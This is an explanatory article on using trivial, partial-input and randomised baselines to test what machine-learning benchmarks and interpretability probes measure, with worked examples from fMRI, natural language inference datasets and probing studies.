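# Trivial and random baselines as tests of what a benchmark measures

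## What a trivial baseline can show about a benchmark

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Researchers treat the score as a measure of some ability, such as understanding a sentence, forecasting a time series or finding out how a neural network works. A baseline is a method they run on the same problems for comparison. A trivial baseline is too simple, or has too little information, to have that ability. If a trivial baseline scores as well as a serious method, the score no longer supports the claim that the serious method has the ability, and researchers have to find out why the scores match.

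### The salmon in the scanner

The best-known demonstration of the idea comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead fish into a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person felt. They then ran a common analysis of the time, which divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels and tests each voxel separately. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significantly stronger signal during the photographs than during rest, and several of them sat together in the brain cavity. (Retellings often speak of voxels for emotion. The test compared photographs with rest, never one emotion with another.)

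The analysis used a threshold of p < 0.001, which about one voxel in a thousand would pass by chance if there were no real activity. If the 8,064 tests were independent, that would produce about eight false alarms. But neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, and the software's smoothing makes them more similar, so false alarms tend to come in clumps that look like an active region. The team repeated the test with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. One limits the probability of any false alarm in the whole volume, and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when the team raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

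In the 2010 journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues also reported that 193 of 260 fMRI papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected their results, as had 15 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. Most of the field already did what they recommended, and Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the poster was aimed at the minority who did not. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about correction.

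The salmon served as a null model, meaning a system that researchers know lacks what they are looking for and run through the same analysis as the real subject. It showed that the uncorrected analysis could report activity where there was none, but not how many published findings were false, a number Bennett and colleagues called unknown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks.

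### From noise to regularities

The salmon's voxels were noise, and a statistical correction removed them. Misleading signals in benchmarks are harder to remove because they are often real patterns in the data, which a larger sample only makes clearer. In the Story Cloze task, a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) recounts that an earlier team achieved the best score at the time with a linear classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings. Nobody had intended style to predict the right answer. A pattern that lets a system predict the answer without the ability being tested is called an exploitable regularity.

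Story Cloze may still be useful for some purposes despite this result. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) adopt the principle from educational testing that validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of a score. The style classifier undermines the interpretation that a high score requires following the story. If the classifier had failed, that interpretation would still be unproven, because some other shortcut might have worked.

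### Terms from interpretability

Trivial baselines have become an active topic in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses.

A network computes its output from its input in a series of steps, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Large language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. The model holds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward block processes each token by itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, stress that this running sum, called the residual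 stream, is additive. This matters for baselines because it lets information about the input words pass through a layer whether or not that layer has learned anything.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how early studies used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can use, but not whether the network itself uses it.

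Single units of a network, its neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to recover those directions. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector x that it receives, and in its simplest form it computes

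z = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Dz + c,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so that x̂ comes close to x while only a few entries of z differ from zero. Each hidden unit is a latent. A latent has a direction, which is its column of D, and a pattern of firing, which is the set of inputs on which its entry of z is above zero. The columns of D together form the dictionary. Direction and firing pattern can come apart, so a test of one does not automatically test the other.

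*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit as a small directed subgraph of internal variables whose values suffice, under specified interventions, to reproduce a behaviour. An intervention here means overwriting some activations and watching how the output changes.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so nobody can mark a proposed circuit or latent right or wrong. Researchers therefore build ground-truth testbeds, where they know the answer in advance. They write a network by hand, train one to contain a planted mechanism, or generate data from a causal graph they chose, and then check whether a method recovers what they built in.

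### What each baseline withholds

Trivial baselines differ in what they go without, and that determines what a method's lead over them can mean.

| What the baseline lacks | Example | What a lead over it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the distribution of labels | Random guessing; always giving the most common answer (majority class) | Some use of the problem |
| Part of the input | Partial-input baseline: story endings without the story | Use of the missing part |
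| Model capacity | A single linear layer; sorting variables by one statistic | Use of more complex structure |
| Training of the network under study | Randomised network: same architecture, random weights | Something that training produced |
| Learning of the feature directions | Random dictionary: directions drawn at random | Something the dictionary learned |
| Access to the model | Input-only predictor: sees the model's text, none of its weights or activations | Information from inside the model |

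Label-only baselines take the least effort to run and are the easiest to forget. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for assessing benchmarks, gives full marks on this criterion only when the developers state random performance for every task. The baseline score is sometimes neither zero nor one divided by the number of options. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 tasks in the retail part of τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents.

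Scoring above chance is also weak evidence for most claims about networks. A probe may do so by using information that was already in the words and that an untrained network would preserve just as well. To claim that training produced the information, a researcher has to show that the probe scores higher on the trained network than on the randomised one.

The comparison is easiest to interpret when the baseline lacks only one thing that the method has. The Story Cloze classifier was given only the endings and also had little capacity, so a larger model that beat it might have used the story or might just have been better at detecting differences in style. Testing the larger model on the endings alone would distinguish between these explanations.

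### Four readings of a tie

If a baseline and a serious method get the same score, the tie may be due to a small sample. On 100 problems, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is enough to hide a modest lead. If the tie persists with more data, there are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same benchmark.

A benchmark may leak answers through a pattern that systems can exploit. To test for this, researchers remove the pattern, leave the problems otherwise unchanged, and score both the trivial baseline and the serious method again. If both scores fall, both systems were relying on the leak. If only the baseline's score falls, the serious method had the ability all along, but the original benchmark could not show it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports a before-and-after comparison of this kind on Frontier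 Science problems for which agents had access to a source of answers. Without the source, the score on the same problems fell by 0.447, the smallest drop among the paper's five paired cases; the largest was 1.00.

A trivial baseline can also score well because the task demands little. An idle agent passes five τ-bench tasks because their correct outcome requires no change to the database and no output, not because the answer has leaked. Benchmark scores alone can make an easy task look just like a leaky one. Running the baseline on new problems from the setting the claim is about, collected by other people using a different procedure, helps tell them apart. The baseline's score should fall on these problems if it relied on a regularity introduced by the benchmark's construction, and stay high if the task is easy. Harder problems of the same type then show whether the serious method can do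 more than the baseline.

An insensitive metric produces ties between systems that behave quite differently. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads stored records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, then answering "unsafe" every time gives precision π, recall 1 and

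F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this constant answer outscored five of 21 models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.012 above the constant answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records, can be computed from the same outputs without new runs. It gives the constant answer 0.5 and o3-mini 0.76. Researchers can also score an oracle, a method that has the true answers. If even the oracle barely beats the baseline, no method could have done better under that metric.

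The remaining possibility is that the benchmark is sound and the method is weak. Showing this requires a positive control, which is another method that beats the baseline with the same access, on the same problems and under the same metric. The oracle can't serve as the control, because its high score shows that correct answers score well but not that an ordinary method could work them out from the data it has. The makers of a ground-truth testbed can also plant a stronger signal and check whether the method finds it. If nothing beats the baseline even then, it is still a guess that the method is weak.

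### The baseline-corrected score

A raw score hides how much of it came free. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, gives a plain case: a score of 0.5 is pure chance on its multi-select questions, where every option is a coin flip, and well above chance on a question with four options and one answer. The remedy is to rescale:

baseline-corrected score = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

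A result of 0 means the method matched the baseline, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. Negative results mean it did worse than the baseline, and FactoryBench includes them in its averages. The formula has long been used in clustering research, where even a random grouping partly matches the true one. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the general version, with a random model's expected score as the baseline and the score at perfect agreement as the ceiling. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) instead uses a random guess or a default recipe as the baseline and an oracle or the strongest recorded solution as the ceiling, and fixes both when it builds each problem.

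An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the makers of a testbed plant four rules in a small network, and a method has to read the activations and name the rule that the network applied to each of 200 prompts. The most common rule governs 40% of the prompts, so the majority-class baseline scores 0.40. An input-only predictor, which reads the prompts and never sees the network, scores 0.70. The method scores 0.76. On one prompt in ten two rules apply and the answer key lists only one of them, picked at random, so an oracle that knows the rules but not the key gets half of those wrong and scores 0.95. Then:

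- against the majority class, the method's corrected score is (0.76 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.65;
- against the input-only predictor, it is (0.76 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.24.

Both figures are correct, but only 0.24 is relevant to the claim that the method learns something from the network's activations. Readers can't tell what a corrected score shows unless the report names the baseline.

The correction also magnifies noise. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the raw 0.76 is about 0.03. Dividing by 0.25 raises that to 0.12, before counting any uncertainty in the baseline, so the corrected score of 0.24 is only two standard errors from zero. If the input-only predictor had scored 0.93, a single prompt would have changed the corrected score by 0.25. For this reason, *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which scores AI agents on tuning the settings of machine-learning models, limits each task's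 corrected score to the range from −1 to 1. The limit keeps a few tasks with tiny gaps from dominating the average, but it doesn't make those tasks informative.

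## 2018: classifiers that read only half of an inference problem

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it must accept as true, and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Many researchers regarded NLI as a general test of language understanding, since whether one sentence follows from another can depend on almost any feature of language.

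Early NLI datasets held at most tens of thousands of pairs. In 2015, a team at Stanford University used crowd workers to build a much larger one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. MultiNLI followed the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

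Workers therefore knew the label before they wrote the sentence. Workers who have to write many false sentences soon find quick ways to do it, and different workers tend to find the same ones.

### What the hypotheses give away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether these habits were strong enough to predict the label. They trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. This off-the-shelf classifier, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for the majority-class baseline. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for genres that also appeared in the training data and 52.3% for new genres, compared with a majority-class baseline of about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

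To find the telltale words, the team computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Entailed hypotheses favoured general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably used to replace a specific dog, guitar or beach. Neutral ones added plausible details ("tall", "sad") or a reason ("because"). Contradictions contained "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. They also contained "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The dog example above comes from SNLI's own instructions to workers, and the team suspected that it had suggested some of these habits.

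Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens, while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so no single word contributed much to fastText's 67% accuracy. Because the classifier combined many weak clues, deleting a short list of suspicious words would not have fixed the dataset.

The team then split each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had mislabelled. They ran three strong NLI models of the time on the full examples in both parts, including the premises.

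| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

(Accuracy in percent; the MultiNLI columns use the genres seen in training.)

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues, but the split supports only a weaker claim. fastText scores zero on the hard part by construction, and a model that used only the same clues would score close to zero too. DIIN got 72.7% of the hard SNLI examples right, so it must have used a good deal of other information. On the easy examples, the clues and the premise point to the same label, so accuracy cannot show which the model followed. Some hard examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the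 clues, such as a subtle inference or a doubtful label.

Training only on hard examples would not solve the problem either. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across labels instead.

### Ten datasets

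Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using InferSent, a neural NLI model, without access to the premise. The datasets differ in where the hypotheses came from. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote hypotheses for a given label. In "judged" datasets, people labelled automatically assembled pairs. "Recast" datasets convert material from another language task into sentence pairs.

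| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
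| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

(Test sets, except for MultiNLI, where the figures come from the development set.)

The classifier beat the majority class on six datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published result, 80.6%. This success was partly legitimate, because SPR's hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, and some can be judged without a premise. For instance, anyone who knows what experts are can accept that some experts were sentient. On FN+, however, the classifier had apparently learned to detect bad grammar. The dataset's makers swapped words automatically, and bad swaps produced broken sentences. In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly called not entailed.

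SICK, MPE, ADD-1 and DPR passed the test, because the classifier did no better on them than the majority class. They are also the four smallest datasets, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. DPR's pass is especially doubtful. Its premises contain an ambiguous pronoun, and each hypothesis repeats the premise with the pronoun filled in. For example, "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis therefore contains almost everything in the premise, and a system with some common sense could answer from the hypothesis alone, even though this classifier, at 50% accuracy, could not.

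### How much of a score needs the premise

Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, published a convenient pair of numbers. He trained the same small language model, ELECTRA-small, on SNLI twice. With both sentences it reached 88.32%, and with the hypothesis alone 69.37%. Random guessing gives 33.33%, so the share of the above-chance accuracy that is available without the premise is

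(69.37 − 33.33) / (88.32 − 33.33) = 36.04 / 54.99 ≈ 0.66.

A model that is given only the hypothesis, without the premise, can reproduce about two thirds of what looks like skill at inference. With the ceiling set at 100%, the full model's baseline-corrected score is 0.82 against random guessing and 0.62 against the hypothesis-only model.

The 0.66 does not measure the share of the full model's success that comes from clues in the hypothesis, because the two models are separate and the full one may have reached the same answers by comparing the sentences. The 18.95-point gap between them is also a net figure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies such baselines to models that diagnose the mistakes of AI agents, points out that a difference in accuracy equals gains minus losses. Access to the premise might have corrected about 19% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected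 about 25% and spoiled 6%.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

After 2018, researchers began to treat a low score from a partial-input baseline as evidence that a dataset was sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, objected that a dataset can contain a trivial pattern that no model given only one part of the input can detect.

They showed this by building such patterns into SNLI. In the first version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels, so it can't do better than chance, while a model with the full input only has to read the label in the premise.

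A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so the second version hides the label in both sentences. Each premise receives one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis one of B, D and F. The pair determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
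| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, both partial-input baselines score at chance, while a model with the full input can label every example correctly without understanding any of the words.

Feng and colleagues also looked for patterns of this kind that occur naturally in real data. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.28% accuracy on SNLI with the full input and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9% of examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The classifier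 correctly chose contradiction. In the most similar training examples, a child smiles at a camera and the hypothesis has someone crying.

Feng and colleagues called the extra noun useless to a human reader, but this part of their case is weaker. People do tend to smile at cameras. In their other example, the hypothesis has a boy playing with toys, and the noun "train" is weak evidence that he has a toy. Part of the 4.5 points may therefore come from ordinary guesses about the scene. Gururangan and colleagues report a cleaner example. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that also occur in their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can exploit that overlap without understanding either sentence, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it.

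SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset from 2018, showed the practical risk. Its makers selected wrong answers that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not distinguish from the right ones, but BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data, repeats the warning that near-chance performance on part of the input doesn't guarantee that the data is free of cues.

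### Whether full models use the premise

The success of a partial-input baseline is also easy to over-interpret. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the relevant context is missing, but may still learn to do the task properly when it is available.

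To find out which of these a model had done, they chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise puts the girl in a lush green field, which makes the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new premise puts her on an ox in the Sahara. The hypothesis is unchanged, so its clues now point to the wrong label. They made 300 such edits, 50 for each way of changing one label to another, and another 300 to examples from a related task, in which a system decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

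The tested model, RoBERTa, had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set with the full input and 70% with the hypothesis alone. It averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI examples and about 75% on the related task. A word-counting model with access to both sentences got 16% and 24%, so the old clues did mislead a model that depended on them. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, although its training data did not require it.

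RoBERTa did much worse on edits that turned a neutral example into an entailment. It labelled only 21 of 50 correctly, although Srikanth and Rudinger summarise their results as consistently above 70%. Workers had written neutral hypotheses by adding invented details, and RoBERTa often did not predict entailment even when the new premise supported those details.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the hand editing with an automatic test that works on many datasets. They take examples that a model has labelled entailment or contradiction and swap in a premise from a random other example. The two sentences now have nothing to do with each other, and a model that pays attention to the premise should change its answer. (Simply deleting the premise would be less informative, because a model may behave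 oddly on a kind of input it has never met.)

The results depended on the dataset. Models trained on RTE, a small older NLI dataset, changed their answer in 97% to 100% of cases. Models trained on MultiNLI did so in only 46.9% to 81.8%, so they often still answered entailment or contradiction when the premise was unrelated. A high partial-input baseline did not predict how often models changed their answers. On three reading-comprehension datasets, the baseline beat the majority class by 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Where the baseline's lead was under 10 points, nearly all models were attentive.

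These findings are compatible with Srikanth and Rudinger's, which concern SNLI. Elazar and colleagues had to exclude SNLI because its captions are so similar that a random premise made the hypothesis neutral in only 70% of the pairs they checked. Their test is also fairly lenient. They point out that a model that only looks for shared words would pass it, since unrelated sentences share few words.

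The same team then added swapped pairs, labelled neutral, to the MultiNLI training data. The share of answers that T5-large, another language model, changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Because the training pairs came from the same procedure as the test, the improvement shows that the model learned to recognise unrelated premises, but it may still rely on clues when the premise is relevant.

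Another approach is to give less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that this reduced a model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%. The evidence is weak because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.80% in another, and Nguyen got 69.37% from the same architecture. This accuracy matters because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right. If the hypothesis-only model is right on 45.80% of examples, agreement of 45.00% is about what a perfect model would show. If it is right on 57.7%, agreement could not have fallen to 45.00% without a much larger loss of accuracy.

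### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write hypotheses in place of crowd workers, but their hypotheses also contain patterns that reveal the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses alone reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on hypotheses that human workers wrote for the same premises.

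The models repeated phrases far more than crowd workers do. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Other words that helped predict the label came from the prompt, much as SNLI's dog example may have influenced the human workers. A classifier trained only on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on human ones (72%), so GPT-4 seems to use some of the same patterns more consistently. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than for SNLI itself, so poor labels don't explain the result. However, they did no filtering, and dataset builders usually do some.

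Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built *SEA-NLI* to test knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs, with instructions to avoid simple negation, words like "always" and "only", and large differences in length. The team then discarded or regenerated every pair that was labelled correctly by either a word-counting classifier or DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model that they assumed knew little about the region. Only 2.07% of the pairs survived the first round. Native speakers reviewed the final set.

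Chomphooyod and colleagues argue that the remaining examples make models depend more on cultural knowledge. The objections raised in 2018 and 2019 apply to this argument. The remaining examples are those on which two particular models failed, just as simple classifiers had failed on SWAG's answers before BERT arrived. Keeping only the examples on which a clue misleads can also reverse what the clue predicts, as with the word "no". DeBERTa-v3 reads both sentences, so the filter removes pairs the model solved by sound inference as well as pairs it solved by a shortcut.

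### Answering without the question or the image

In visual question answering, an image takes the place of the premise. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model answered many of the questions without looking at the image. In Elazar and colleagues' swap test on VQA 2.0, a standard dataset for the task, the vision-language model BLIP changed its answer in 65.1% of cases when given a different image and in 89.6% when given a different question. The roughly one-third of answers that stayed the same after an image swap were not all mistakes. In a hand check of 25 swapped images, the old answer was still correct for four, mostly on yes/no questions whose answer remained "no". Gururangan and colleagues also mention systems that were meant to find the object a phrase describes but performed well without the phrase.

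Today, the usual partial-input test for multiple-choice benchmarks shows a language model the answer options without the question. According to *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that models generally score above chance this way, and the reason remains unclear. The model may have memorised the item or may infer the question from the options. Given the options 4, 9, 16 and 20, for example, a clever test-taker would guess that the question asks which number is not a square.

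This makes the result harder to interpret than a hypothesis-only score. fastText was trained only on the dataset, so its success had to come from regularities there. A large language model has knowledge from outside the dataset and can reason about the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) finds that reasoning models also beat chance when given only the options, but that much longer reasoning does not significantly improve their accuracy. Training a model to reason raised its accuracy more when it was given the question than when it wasn't, which suggests that most of the benefit came from using the question.

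*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, therefore checks separately whether models can answer an item without the question and whether they do so through a shortcut. It has three language models answer from the options alone and takes a majority vote. Models score much higher on items that they can answer this way, but slightly lower, if anything, on those where they use a shortcut. Deleting every item that models can answer without the question would remove many that are merely easy.

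In some newer benchmarks, the regularity is in the labels. When an AI agent fails a task, researchers may ask a model to find the step where the run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that use only a step's position. On 34 failed runs by Llama-3.1-8B in the airline part of τ-bench, the best such rule could match the labelled step 88% of the time. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of τ-bench failures. Most of the others are labelled by convention at the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step, so a rule that always picks the last step nearly always matches the label. On failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule performs close to chance.

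*Auditing Failure Attribution* then tests whether models follow such cues. It moves a cue within a run and leaves the error where it was, so if the model's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change. Srikanth and Rudinger did the reverse, keeping the cue and changing the correct answer.

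## 2018 to 2020: random labels and untrained encoders as controls for probes

A probe may predict parts of speech from a network's activations with 97% accuracy even if the network has learned no grammar. The probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may have learned the grammar from its own examples. The activations may also do little more than identify the current word, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how well word identity alone predicts the tags in the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-tagged newspaper text. A lookup table that gave each word its most common tag was right 89.9% of the time.

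To test probes, researchers left the input whole and took away the network's training or the meaning of the labels.

### An encoder that has learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman tested which training task leads a network to learn the most syntax. They used LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update a vector, the hidden state, at each step. They trained some to translate, some to predict the next word (language modelling), some to predict a neighbouring sentence, and some to reproduce their input (autoencoding), all on the same kind of news text. They then froze the networks and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the hidden states. The probe predicted either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it. For comparison, they trained the same probe on an LSTM with random weights.

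| Task | Sentences for the probe | Most common tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | all (about 40,000) | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | all (about 40,000) | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
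| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

(Accuracy in percent, for the best LSTM layer. The language model reads in both directions and learned from 63 million sentences. The last column is the trained model's lead over the untrained one.)

With a ceiling of 100%, the same language model gets a baseline-corrected score for parts of speech of 3.1 / 6.2 = 0.50 when the probe has all the data and 20.3 / 25.5 = 0.80 when it has 1% of it. A probe's corrected score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how much data the probe had.

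An LSTM with random weights mixes the current word's vector with those of its neighbours but preserves much of the information about those words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe memorised combinations of words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained a probe to name a nearby word from a hidden state. This probe did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage in tagging came from syntax rather than memorised words.

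The test only partly supports that conclusion, because the probe had to name only words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. This leaves out very common words such as "the" and "to", which are the best clues to the part of speech of the word next to them. Trained networks may preserve these words especially well.

The untrained network outscored every trained autoencoder on both tasks when the probe had all its training data, but the best autoencoder scored higher on part-of-speech tagging (82.3% to 74.5%) when the probe had only 1% of the data. So a trained network that scores below an untrained one may still have learned something that helps a probe learn the tags from few examples.

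Earlier work had found that the first layer of a translation network predicted parts of speech better than the second, which could suggest that training stores simple grammar low in the network. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in the untrained LSTM (93.8% against 90.3%), so the architecture alone can produce it. Researchers studying sparse autoencoders later met the same problem with randomised networks.

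### Random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and replace the labels. They draw a random tag for each word type (an entry in the vocabulary), with common tags drawn more often, and give that tag to every token of the type (each occurrence of the word in a text). "Run" might become a determiner and "dog" a preposition, in every sentence. For the control task, they train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these tags. Because the random tags have no connection with grammar, the probe has to memorise which tag belongs to which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

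An invented example shows how the subtraction works. Suppose a test set has 100 tokens, four of which are words that the probe never met in training. A lookup table gets the other 96 control tags right. For the four new words it guesses the most common tag, which is right one time in four, so it scores 97% on the control task. On the real task it makes mistakes on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, and scores 90%. Two other probes do better on the real task:

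| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 90 | 97 | −7 |
| Large neural network | 96 | 91 | 5 |
| Linear classifier | 95 | 65 | 30 |

The large network is one percentage point more accurate than the linear classifier, but it can memorise almost any list of words and tags. Its 96% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech.

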